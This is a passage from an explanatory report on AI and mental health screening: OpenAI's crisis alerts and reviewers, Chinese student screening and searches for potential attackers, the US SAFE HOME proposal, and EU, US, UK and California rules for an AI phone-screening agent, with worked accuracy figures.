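OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. As Rijo points out, OpenAI has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be how many flags reviewers read, how many they referred, and in how many of those referrals the police found a real threat.

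### Missed alerts and overworked reviewers

Independent tests raise doubts about whether the alerts reach their intended recipients. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Later that week, Chakarian reported on a finding that the safeguards had not warned parents about signs of suicide (*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

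A missed alert in a test does not prove that OpenAI would have missed a real child. Its reviewers consider the context and might reasonably conclude that a new account full of scripted messages did not belong to a teenager in danger. But a parent who has linked an account will probably assume that no alert means nothing is wrong. If alerts often fail to arrive, that parent could be less watchful than one who had never heard of the feature. OpenAI could help show how reliable the alerts are by publishing how many teenagers' conversations its system flags, how many of those lead to an alert and how long the alerts take.

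*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that Trusted Contact was difficult to locate and that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up. The feature also does nothing until the chosen contact accepts an invitation, so users need to set it up while they are well, when they have little reason to look for it. If one in 100 users had done so, and if people in crisis were as likely to have done so as anyone else, OpenAI would have a contact to alert for only about 13,500 of the 1.35 million people with explicit signs in a week. Isolated people, who may need an alert most, are also the least likely to have somebody to name.

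This is the same trade-off as with opt-in consent in schools. OpenAI could reduce it without removing the choice, for example by asking every adult once whether they want to name someone.

Each alert to a parent or trusted contact also depends on a reviewer, and there may be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to review millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. A different group may handle Trusted Contact alerts, which OpenAI aims to review within an hour.

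Such a team would struggle to read every flag. In the illustration above, a system with 99.9 percent specificity would raise almost two million flags for suicide each week. At two minutes each, reading them would take roughly 66,000 hours, or the full working week of about 1,650 people. OpenAI can avoid most of this work by showing reviewers only the flags the software ranks as most serious. But its ranking would then determine whose conversations a person reads, so reviewers could correct false alarms but would miss the cases ranked too low.

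### The case for leaving conversations private

Many people assume that nobody is listening when they talk to a chatbot, so they tell it things they would not tell a doctor. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not report self-harm to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of these conversations. A former reviewer, called Sarah in the Pulitzer Center account, felt like someone who read people's diaries for a living.

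Privacy also has practical value for suicide prevention. ChatGPT users who fear an alert might censor themselves, as students in Lawrence did. They might avoid the word "suicide" and so never see the crisis line's number, or switch to a chatbot with no safeguards.

Supporters of detection reply that ChatGPT has to process a message to answer it, and that a chatbot that ignored a suicidal message would be useless and cruel. This is a convincing defence of replying with a crisis line, which the model can do without anyone else finding out. But storing a flag, letting an employee read the conversation and telling an outsider are further intrusions, and each needs its own justification. Immediate danger to someone's life is a strong reason, unlike the company's wish to know more about its users.

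Other people can ask for the data a company stores. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the debate after the shooting as one about protecting the public while also protecting individuals from surveillance by companies and governments. The two kinds of surveillance are connected because governments request user data from OpenAI. The first row comes from a report by OpenAI and the second from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

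| Period | Requests for account details and other non-content data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests. These numbers are small for a product with so many users, and nothing suggests that the authorities were looking for signs of mental illness. But requests more than doubled in half a year. If OpenAI stores a suicide flag with an account, a court or government agency could presumably ask for it, perhaps in a custody dispute or an immigration case unrelated to the person's safety.

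Age prediction creates its own privacy problem. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can return to the ordinary version of ChatGPT by confirming their age through Persona, an outside verification company, but doing so requires them to share more personal information.

Users also have little control over changes to OpenAI's referral criteria. The company can revise them at any time, within any limits set by chatbot safety laws, and it loosened them for violence after the June 2025 ban. It could do the same for self-harm, and the new criteria might apply to what people had already confided in ChatGPT. Users can appeal against a ban, but they cannot reverse a police visit that has already happened.

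OpenAI could follow stronger privacy rules and still respond to people in danger. It could keep the response inside the conversation by default, alert only people the user chose in advance, and reserve police referrals for immediate threats to life. It could also delete a flag as soon as a reviewer dismissed it. In its April 2026 description, OpenAI said that reviewers have limited access to user data and must keep it confidential, but did not specify how long it keeps a flag that turned out to be wrong.

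## Screening for people judged unstable or dangerous in China

OpenAI reports very few of its users to the police. In China, the state runs both the screening and the police, so a person's mental health record can reach the security services more easily. Education authorities regularly screen pupils and students, mainly to find those who need help. Separately, local officials search their neighbourhoods for people who might attack strangers, and stepped up these searches after a series of mass killings in 2024.

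### Compulsory tests for students

Under a 2023 action plan, county education authorities must test pupils at least once a year from the upper years of primary school and keep a mental health record on every student, China Daily reports. Universities must test all new students and keep the results confidential. Under newer guidelines, the most vulnerable pupils, such as orphans and children whose parents work in distant cities, get a personal psychological file and regular home visits, according to Beijing Review (2025).

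Universities choose among several questionnaires. In a common one, students rate 96 statements from 1 to 4. *Types and influencing factors of psychological health among freshmen* explains that the statements cover psychotic symptoms and suicidal thoughts, common psychological problems, and developmental difficulties. Some statements are about coursework, job prospects and whether the student's family is obstructing a romantic relationship, so the answers reveal much more about a student's life than a PHQ-9 score does.

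Little published evidence shows how accurate these tests are. *Parental willingness and influencing factors for school-based mental health screening* finds that most parents in eastern China accept school screening but worry about its accuracy, and notes that research on the question is limited. *Promoting Effect of Horticultural Therapy on College Students' Positive Psychological Quality* cites an average agreement of 79 percent between a 2005 university questionnaire and expert diagnosis. If sensitivity and specificity were both 79 percent and 5 percent of students had a disorder, a university with 10,000 students would flag about 2,400 of them, about 2,000 wrongly.

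### Why students hide their distress

Those figures depend on students answering honestly. For *Institutional masking* (2026), Jia, Liang and colleagues interviewed 25 final-year postgraduates and six staff at three Chinese medical schools. The schools tested everyone once or twice a year, linked each form to the student's phone number, and reported high scores to the university and hospital.

All 25 students knew which answers counted as normal. They feared that a supervisor would think they were weak, or that a record of psychological problems would keep them from getting a hospital job. One said that a friend had answered truthfully, and that the friend's supervisor then got involved and made things much worse.

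Staff had their own reasons not to look closely. An administrator said the form's completion rate was what mattered. A counsellor admitted the service could never handle every student who reported moderate distress, so there was "an unspoken understanding".

A small group of volunteers can't show how common this is, and students with strong views may have been keener to take part. But China Youth Daily (2026) describes similar behaviour at a college in Qingdao. Some departments gave new students a paper health form for parents to sign and an electronic version that needed no signature. Some students reported past psychological treatment only on the electronic version. So requiring a parent's signature can make answers less honest as well as reduce the number of students tested.

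Concealment also makes flags less reliable. If half of the 40 people correctly flagged in the first worked example had hidden their symptoms, the PPV would have fallen from 30 to 17 percent.

The tests still seem to identify some students who have not received help. An official at a college in Sichuan told China Youth Daily that few of the students its tests flagged had ever seen a doctor about their problems. Getting these students care is harder than identifying them, because some parents refuse further assessment or fear that classmates will look down on a child who takes medication.

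### Headbands, pulse clips and AI interviews

Some schools hope that AI will get around dishonest answers. Handan News Network (2026) reports that more than 2,000 pupils at one school in Guangping, a county in Hebei province, wore sensor headbands while answering questions on a tablet. The test took five minutes, and a system that includes a large AI model combined the sensor readings with the answers. The county plans to test all its pupils this way and keep a continually updated file on each.

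People's Daily Overseas Edition (2026) describes several other systems. A Beijing school has bought 50 devices that infer stress and anxiety from a fingertip pulse. A district in Wuxi has built a database on 46,000 students that includes their psychological files and assessments of how their parents raise them. A community centre in Guangzhou has a system with a humanlike agent that can interview young people, which is the closest of these to screening by an AI agent.

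| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Education ministry measures, October 2025 | Official encouragement for AI "psychological assistants" |
| Reports from Guangping, Beijing, Wuxi and Guangzhou | Schools and local services have these systems |
| Makers' and officials' statements about accuracy | Claims without published tests |

China Policy's *MoE backs AI-powered 'psychological assistants'* summarises the ministry's measures, which were the first national student health policy to include such assistants. The local reports come from state media and are good evidence that the equipment exists, but they don't give its sensitivity or specificity. The body sensors in particular are open to doubt. According to a company's advertisement on the portal China.com (2026), the city of Binzhou is still researching how pupils' emotions relate to data from their bodies, which suggests that the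 relationship is far from settled.

A reading that looks scientific can also falsely reassure people. One pupil in Beijing saw a low stress score and asked a teacher whether it meant there was no emotional problem.

The medical students hid their distress to protect themselves from their supervisors and future employers. A device that did work would remove that protection without changing what supervisors and employers do with the result.

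### The search for potential attackers

On November 11, 2024, Fan Weiqiu, a 62-year-old pensioner angry about a divorce settlement, drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, killing at least 35. Within eight days, a former student stabbed eight people to death in Wuxi, and a driver injured 30 outside a primary school in Hunan. President Xi Jinping ordered officials across the country to prevent such attacks.

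Zheng reports in *China's grass-roots officials told to 'sift out losers' to stop random attacks* that local officials had long identified people with money or emotional problems in order to support them, but had already begun looking for those who might attack the public. An official in Zhejiang province said that before a round of surveys in September 2024, the police told local staff to "sift out all these so-called losers" and put them under watch.

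*Going Xianzhong Mode* (Thornton, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Zhuhai looked for people with "four no's and five losses". The four no's were no spouse, no child, no steady income and no property or other assets. The five losses were failed investments, frustrations in life, troubled relationships, psychological imbalance and mental disorder.

Much of the checking fell to grid workers, community staff who each watch over a small area and report to the local government. Auxiliary police, party activists and volunteers helped them, and some cities had already recruited food delivery riders to report what they saw. Thornton notes that most grid workers have no professional training for these duties.

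| Place | What officials did |
|---|---|
| Canglang, Suzhou | Sent 3,800 people to check 21 communities, registered 81,000 residents and listed 83 |
| Licheng, Jinan | Assessed people's mental health at home and confiscated knives and chemicals from those they thought risky |
| Tianjia, Chongqing | Registered 128 residents with mental health problems and gave each a caseworker |
| Dingxi, Gansu | Visited the families of people who seemed paranoid and without hope |
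| Nanchang, in 2023 | Gave people on police watch lists a colour code and scanned the faces of "red" residents every half-hour |

The Dingxi case comes from Bloomberg's *China's Lone-Wolf Attacks Pose Challenge for Xi's Security State* (2024) and the others from Thornton. Many of the details come from local authorities' own announcements, which are believable as a record of what officials wanted their superiors to see but may exaggerate how thorough the work was.

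### Most people on the lists are harmless

The authorities mainly argue that they have to protect the public, and many residents were frightened enough to welcome extra security. Official notices also promised help for the people they listed. The criteria have some basis, since people who carried out such attacks often had a history of money troubles, isolation or broken relationships.

But these problems are also common among people who never hurt anyone. Of the 83 people listed in Suzhou, 48 were included because of failed investments and 15 because of a diagnosed mental disorder. At the same rate, lists across China would include about 1.4 million people. One study that Thornton cites counted 17 mass killings in 2024, the most of any year since 2000. Even if every attacker had been on a list, only about one listed person in 84,000 would have carried out an attack that year. Censorship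 probably hides some cases, but with ten times as many attacks the figure would still be one in 8,400.

A list this inaccurate could still be useful if it were used only to help the people on it. Bloomberg reported that prosecutors in one Guangdong city began clearing a backlog of cases from residents unhappy with the courts. This could resolve a real grievance whether or not the person was dangerous. Confiscating someone's kitchen knives or scanning their face all day is much harder to justify when the list is so often wrong.

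Nobody has shown that the searches prevent attacks. A police station in Nanchang reported "zero trouble" from the people it watched, but most of them would probably have caused none anyway. Thornton argues that the searches may make things worse by stigmatising people who already feel shut out. One analysis of 20 attacks found that the attackers had been excluded from jobs, public services or close relationships. That analysis has the same weakness as the official criteria, since it did not compare the attackers with excluded people who remained peaceful. The searches could plausibly deepen someone's resentment, but nobody knows how large that risk is.

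### Is AI choosing the people on the lists?

Officials want more automation. After the Zhuhai attack, Yin Bai, a senior party official responsible for law enforcement, called for mining the "rich" supply of legal data to identify people who pose a risk. Radio Free Asia's *China plans big data warning system to prevent public killings* (2024) describes this as part of a wider effort to predict people's behaviour.

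China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) examined patents for systems that would screen for people judged unstable or dangerous. Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports on people's personality traits and long-term emotional states. The proposal's risk factors include serious mental illness and tense family relationships, so someone living with an abusive parent could be rated more dangerous because of the abuse.

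A law university in Chongqing designed a system to screen petitioners, people who ask the authorities to correct an injustice. It would use cameras and noise sensors to detect strong emotion when petitioners meet officials. It would also classify them as high-risk if they had gone more than a year without steady work or had not left home for seven days. Unemployment and withdrawal can accompany depression, so the system could flag a depressed person as a threat to others.

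A patent is not evidence that anyone uses the system, and China Media Project calls full deployment an open question. Vendors' claims are also weak evidence. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police technology fair in June 2026 said their equipment could assess suspects' mental state and risk level. One firm, Tiandy, claimed more than 90 percent accuracy for a camera, but this figure was for measuring vital signs such as heart rate, not for telling a dangerous person from a nervous one.

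The clearest reports of actual use involve simpler tasks. Nanchang used cameras to track people whom officials had already classified. Police in Yunnan use the Chinese model DeepSeek to predict which areas need more patrols, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. No reliable report seems to show an AI system independently classifying people as mentally unstable and dangerous.

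*AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and notes that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025. That drop alone doesn't show that AI caused it. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), a RAND study, describes AI as a way to work around a fragmented security bureaucracy and warns that it may create new vulnerabilities.

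### How a health flag becomes a security flag

A mental health record can reach security officials when agencies combine their data. Hangzhou's police have a cloud service, the "Public Security Brain", which Thornton says is meant to connect separate systems. A military-linked laboratory in Henan has proposed combining government records with social media and video to track groups such as migrant workers and parolees. Wuxi's student database serves an education programme, and nothing published seems to show that police use it. But the programme also works with neighbourhood service centres, and records are easier to use for a new purpose when several agencies can open them.

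Officials' incentives also push them to treat distress as danger. After the Zhuhai attack, the authorities blamed the heads of the city's government and police and replaced them, according to AsiaNews' *In wake of massacre Beijing resets government and security bodies in Zhuhai* (2024). There seems to be no case of an official losing a job for listing a harmless person. An official who faces no penalty for a wrong listing has a reason to list anyone with even a tiny chance of becoming violent. Only the work of watching people limits the list, and AI would reduce that work.

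Medical schools, by contrast, have reason to flag too few students, because their staff must report that students took the test and each flag creates work they can't manage. If the police began to rely on student records, schools might fear blame for missing an attacker and flag more students. Students would then have an even stronger reason to lie.

People on a list have little chance of correcting their entries. Thornton cites a legal blog which found that grid workers can rarely produce documents authorising them to collect information, and that their questions often break privacy rules. China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law gives people the right to see and correct their data, but exempts state bodies when telling the person would obstruct official duties. People can't dispute an entry they don't know about, and no published procedure seems to let them appeal against being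 listed as a potential attacker.

### Psychiatric labels as a political weapon

Governments have used psychiatry against their critics before. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed illness that could occur without hallucinations and could include a desire to reform society among its signs. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the practice in 1977, and the Soviet psychiatric society, facing expulsion, left in 1983.

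Robin Munro documented similar abuses in China in *Dangerous Minds* (2002), a report published by Human Rights Watch and the Geneva Initiative on Psychiatry. Police-run psychiatric hospitals held political dissidents, persistent petitioners and followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, as well as mentally ill people who had committed violent crimes. In 2004 the Chinese Society of Psychiatrists acknowledged that some of its members had misdiagnosed Falun Gong followers, but it blamed poor training and denied that the misdiagnosis was systematic.

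A mental health law that took effect in 2013 made voluntary treatment the general rule. It still allows involuntary commitment of people with serious disorders who endanger others, and lets the police bring people in for diagnosis. In 2018 Dong Yaoqiong filmed herself throwing ink on a poster of Xi Jinping, and the authorities sent her to a psychiatric hospital.

Published accounts of the searches since 2024 mostly describe visits, registration and monitoring, which are milder than commitment. But the earlier abuses required a psychiatrist's diagnosis, which some psychiatrists refused to give. Grid workers can record a "psychological imbalance" without a psychiatrist. An AI agent could do the same for millions of people, and its operator could add complaints against officials to the list of warning signs, as the Chongqing patent comes close to doing.

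### The American SAFE HOME proposal

Some people in the White House have also supported the idea of predicting violence from signs of mental illness. In August 2019, after mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton, Ivanka Trump asked whether a proposed health research agency, HARPA, could find new ways to stop such attacks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), advisers to the campaign for HARPA quickly wrote a three-page proposal called SAFE HOME, short for "Stopping Aberrant Fatal Events by Helping Overcome Mental Extremes".

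The project would have studied whether phones and smart watches could detect when mentally ill people were about to become violent. Chief Healthcare Executive's *White House Considers AI to Predict Mass Violence* reports that the project would have used AI and volunteers' data, possibly including some from voice-activated home devices. Splinter puts the cost at $40 million to $60 million over four years.

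The proposal promised "high specificity and sensitivity", but mass shootings are so rare that even a very accurate test would mostly flag people who weren't planning one. If 100 of 260 million American adults were planning a mass shooting, a test with 99 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity would find 99 of them and wrongly flag about 260,000 other people.

The focus on mental illness was another weakness. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing (2019) welcomed research on mass violence but pointed out that people with serious mental illness commit less than 4 percent of all violence and less than a third of mass violence. Even a perfect detector limited to this group would therefore miss more than two-thirds of mass violence. The conservative group Eagle Forum also attacked the plan in *Talking Points Against the SAFE HOME Proposal of High Tech Red Flagging* (2019).

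Using volunteers would have made SAFE HOME far less coercive than the Chinese searches, but less useful for its stated purpose, because someone planning a massacre is unlikely to volunteer. To find such people, the government would have had to collect data from everyone without asking. The first Trump administration never created HARPA. Congress set up a similar agency, ARPA-H, in 2022 under President Biden, but SAFE HOME does not appear to have gone ahead there or anywhere else.

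## The rules that apply to an AI screening programme

SAFE HOME never reached the stage where it would have needed permission. A working programme would need it, and the rules would depend on where it ran, who ran it and how its makers described it. Suppose an AI agent phones every adult in a region of a million people, talks to each for a few minutes, scores the call for depression and refers those above a threshold to a clinic. If it were as accurate as the hypothetical test in the first worked example, then at 5 percent prevalence it would flag 135,000 people, 95,000 of them wrongly.

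### Health data and automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless an exception in Article 9 applies. Three exceptions could cover the phone programme: explicit consent, preventive medicine carried out under a duty of secrecy, and a substantial public interest set out in law. The agent could ask for consent at the start of each call, but the GDPR's preamble states that consent may not be freely given when a public authority asks for it. A health service would therefore more naturally rely on the exception for preventive medicine.

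Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. When such a decision relies on health data, only explicit consent or a substantial public interest can justify it, so a screening programme could not use preventive medicine as its justification.

| Legal ground | A clinician decides on referrals | The agent decides alone |
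|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Allowed | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Preventive medicine | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Substantial public interest, set out in law | Allowed | Allowed, with safeguards |

The operator could argue that a referral is not a significant decision, because people can ignore it. That is plausible for a letter suggesting a doctor's appointment, but not for a visit from a crisis team.

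Having a clinician sign each referral might not solve the problem either. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A clinician who approved nearly every flag within seconds would be relying on the AI much as the lenders in that case relied on SCHUFA's scores.

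### What the AI Act bans and what it has postponed

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines, the medical exception is narrow and does not cover systems for detecting depression or burnout among employees or students. The ban would not affect the phone programme, which calls people as residents, but an employer that used the same agent to check on its staff would probably break the law.

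The guidelines apply the ban only to systems that use biometric data, such as the sound of a voice. The ban probably wouldn't cover a system that reads transcripts, as Lorenzoni and colleagues' pipeline does. This distinction is odd, since what people say can reveal more about them than how they sound.

The Act also places duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The phone agent could be high-risk because it infers emotions from voices or because it is a medical device that needs outside certification. But a new regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The later dates below come from Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation.

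| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the postponement does not cover AI systems that interact directly with people. In December 2026 the agent would therefore have to tell people it is a machine, but it would not yet have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy or human oversight. Europe's older medical device rules would still apply, and they usually require an outside body to certify diagnostic software.

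### When American law treats the agent as a medical device

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a law against nuisance calls. Most callers therefore need a person's consent before using one. People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or $500 million for a million calls. The commission does not apply the rule to state governments on official business, but the rule would in effect make a private company's programme opt-in.

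The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which describes the low-risk products that the agency does not actively regulate, excludes any product with a stated purpose of screening. A company that sold the phone agent as a depression screener would therefore need FDA authorisation.

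No comparable product has FDA authorisation. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker run by an app company, counted 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. The FDA has authorised simpler software that helps clinicians assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and diagnose autism.

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI in mental health. The agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) explains that the committee first discussed an imaginary chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult diagnosed with depression. The committee then considered riskier versions, including one sold without a prescription that would diagnose and treat people with no clinician involved.

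That version is the closest to the phone programme. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee thought it much riskier than the prescribed chatbot. Diagnosis means ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and members did not think AI could do these things reliably. They wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials and a system that would stop or bring in a person when it was unsure. They considered a device covering several conditions riskier still.

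Models have improved since then, but the concern about other illnesses remains. One of the psychologists who rated PsyCIDRA's interviews in 2026 marked it down for failing to rule out physical causes. The phone agent would do less than the imaginary device, because it refers people without diagnosing or treating them. Its makers could fairly ask for a lower standard of evidence, provided a clinician actually examines everyone it flags.

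The FDA followed the meeting with a discussion paper on August 18, 2026. Its page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper would grade a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An agent would rank high on independence if it referred people on its own, and high on potential harm if it missed suicidal callers.

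But the paper does not explain which products count as devices. It notes that agents may raise special risks and asks whether they need extra oversight, without proposing any. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

Other FDA initiatives are poorly suited to screening. Moen reports that a pilot scheme for digital health devices covers depression and anxiety, but only for products used alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The agency also plans guidance on evidence for digital mental health devices, but the title of that guidance refers only to treatment.

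### California's chatbot law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. An agent that called each person only once for screening would not qualify. One that called every month and remembered the last conversation might qualify, unless it fell under the exemption for bots used only for a business's operational purposes.

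Operators of companion chatbots must have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they made and how they detect suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

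The law requires companies to detect suicidal users but not to report how accurately they do it. A company could report a million referrals without anyone learning how many went to people who were not suicidal, how many suicidal users it missed, or whether anybody got help. Adding a sample of checked conversations to the report would provide some of this information. California passed further chatbot laws in September 2026, including limits on sessions, but *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes their purpose as protecting children.

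### The British committee that can say no

The UK National Screening Committee comes closest to judging a programme as a whole. It advises ministers and the health services of the four UK nations on whether to start, change or stop screening. Anyone can propose a topic. The committee reviews the evidence, consults the public and checks the proposal against criteria developed from Wilson and Jungner's principles.

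Two of the committee's criteria would be especially hard for the phone programme to meet. One requires high-quality randomised trials showing that the programme reduces illness or death. The other requires enough staff and facilities for diagnosis and treatment to be in place before screening begins. The committee already recommends against screening all adults for depression.

The committee also reviews existing programmes, but ministers make the final decision on whether to end one. In 2016 England stopped testing pregnant women for immunity to rubella, after the committee advised that the test no longer met its criteria.

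A company can avoid this process by not asking the NHS for a national programme. The committee has no power over private screening, so the company could sell its calls to employers or directly to the public. It could also offer them to a local health service as "case-finding", which can be hard to distinguish from screening. Between 2006 and 2013, for example, the NHS paid family doctors to ask patients with diabetes or heart disease two standard questions about depression, outside the national screening programmes.

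The company would still have to follow British data law. In 2025 Parliament loosened the general rule on automated decisions but kept tight limits on those that use health data. The company would also have to follow the rules on medical devices, although these have let the makers of much stand-alone software certify it themselves. Neither set of rules requires anyone to assess whether calling everybody does more good than harm.

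### Wellness products, second uses and failing programmes

The easiest way to avoid device regulation in the United States is to describe the programme differently. Suppose the company stopped mentioning depression and offered a weekly "wellbeing call" that gave each person a "balance score". The FDA's wellness guidance allows a product to tell users that seeing a professional may be helpful, as long as it names no disease, calls no result abnormal and gives no clinical threshold. The agent could still ask the same questions, make the same mistakes and send the same people to their doctors.

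The FDA could reply that a product that talks to suicidal people is not low-risk. But it does not plan to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that how the policy applies to generative AI remains unclear. At the FDA's meeting, Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, argued that the categories overlap because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the chatbot company Slingshot AI, thought existing rules already dealt with the main risks of wellness products. A reasonable test would be what the product does after a user gives a worrying answer, whatever its maker calls it.

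A company could also screen people without phoning them. A bank, for example, could run depression-detection software on the customer calls it already records. In the EU, the GDPR restricts new uses of existing data, and in 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that its extra protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. In the United States, the main federal health privacy law covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a bank's customer records. Some states go further, including Washington, whose My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data.

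At the FDA's meeting, Grace Chang, the founder of Kintsugi, presented a system that screens people's voices for depression and anxiety during routine conversations. Kintsugi has since closed and is releasing its models to the public, as Chang announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*. This benefits researchers, who can now test the models openly, but an organisation could also run them on its own recordings, with no seller to answer a regulator's questions.

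The hardest regulatory gap to close concerns programmes that work as described but help nobody. A European data protection authority can ban unlawful processing, and the FDA can order the recall of a dangerous device, but neither is responsible for finding out whether people who got a call are better off than people who did not. Japan's neuroblastoma test was painless and found real tumours, so such rules would have given nobody a reason to stop it.

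Responsibility for harm to individuals is also unsettled. One member of the FDA committee asked whether it would fall on developers, clinicians or patients. Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, answered that the organisations deploying a system are usually liable. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, worried that companies could use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against people they had harmed.

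### A trial large enough to detect a small benefit

Requiring a randomised trial before launch is the most direct protection against useless screening, but the trial would have to be very large. In the earlier example of why accurate tests may not help, screening 1,000 people led to one extra recovery. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting that benefit, and how many it would need if better follow-up doubled the benefit.

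| People whom the researchers randomise | One helped per 1,000 screened | Two helped per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 740,000 | 180,000 |
| Only those the agent flags | 59,000 | 15,000 |

A trial that randomises only flagged people can be much smaller, but it cannot detect harm from the call itself. Even so, detecting the smaller benefit would take most of the region's 135,000 flags, and few companies could run a trial that size before launch. A health service could instead run the trial during the programme's first year, randomly assigning flagged people to the new referral or usual care, with immediate help for anyone in danger. The FDA committee also wanted independent investigators to run trials, which would matter here because the operator would have much to lose from a negative result.

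### Publishing accuracy for each group

Publishing the PPV for each large group would show whether the agent's flags are less reliable for, say, older people or speakers of a minority language. If a group's PPV is about 30 percent, clinicians would need to interview roughly 320 flagged people in that group to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. Ten groups would take about 3,200 interviews, which two clinicians could do in a year.

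However, a PPV can mislead on its own. It would be 47 percent instead of 30 in a group where depression was twice as common, even if the test worked equally well for everyone. It also leaves out people the agent missed, and the suicide model that Coley and colleagues tested failed Black patients mainly by missing cases. Operators should therefore publish sensitivity too. Measuring it takes more work, because clinicians would find only about 12 people with depression among 1,000 whom the agent did not flag.

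European operators may have hesitated to collect ethnicity data for such checks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus has widened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, so operators now have less excuse for not collecting ethnicity data.

### Keeping results from police, employers and insurers

A ban on access to screening results deals with the harm that sickle cell carriers suffered and that people on Chinese lists now risk. It has to bind both the operator and those who might want the results. Otherwise an employer could ask applicants to show their scores, and few people who need a job would refuse.

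The United States has a partial model in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which forbids employers and health insurers to use genetic information against people. The Act would now protect many sickle cell carriers, but it does not cover life insurance or the armed forces, so carriers could still face restrictions like those the military once imposed. A law on screening results would need to cover both life insurance and the armed forces.

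A complete ban on police access would be hard to defend if someone told the agent about a plan to kill. An exception could cover only an immediate threat to life, require a named person to decide whether to use it, and give the police only the information they need that day. An operator could also tell people about the exception before the first question, although some would then say less.

### Reviewers and clinics with enough time

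Human review protects people from wrong flags only if reviewers have time to disagree. Reviewing 135,000 flags at 20 minutes each would occupy about 26 clinicians for a year, while one-minute reviews would need little more than one clinician. Without a rule, an operator has a strong reason to choose one-minute reviews. When a member of the FDA committee raised this problem, Chase Chick, who runs the company Gray Sky AI, replied that regulations must require enough licensed staff for the number of users.

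A minimum review time would help, but in Dratsch and colleagues' study, radiologists who had time to look still followed wrong suggestions. A regulator could test reviewers by slipping in flags it knows are wrong and publishing how many they reject. If reviewers approve nearly all of these flags, their review is not working as a safeguard.

Guaranteed care for flagged people addresses a different risk, that the programme finds illness and leaves it untreated. Rollwage reported that an assessment took 41.6 minutes with a chatbot's help. At that rate, assessing all 135,000 flagged people would occupy about 55 clinicians for a year, before any treatment. A region with ten clinicians to spare could assess about 24,500 people a year, so it could call about 180,000 adults a year.

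The simplest guarantee is therefore to have the agent stop phoning whenever the wait for an assessment passes a set limit, say four weeks. That wait should be calculated across everyone in the queue, including patients who asked for help themselves.

### Deletion dates and stopping rules

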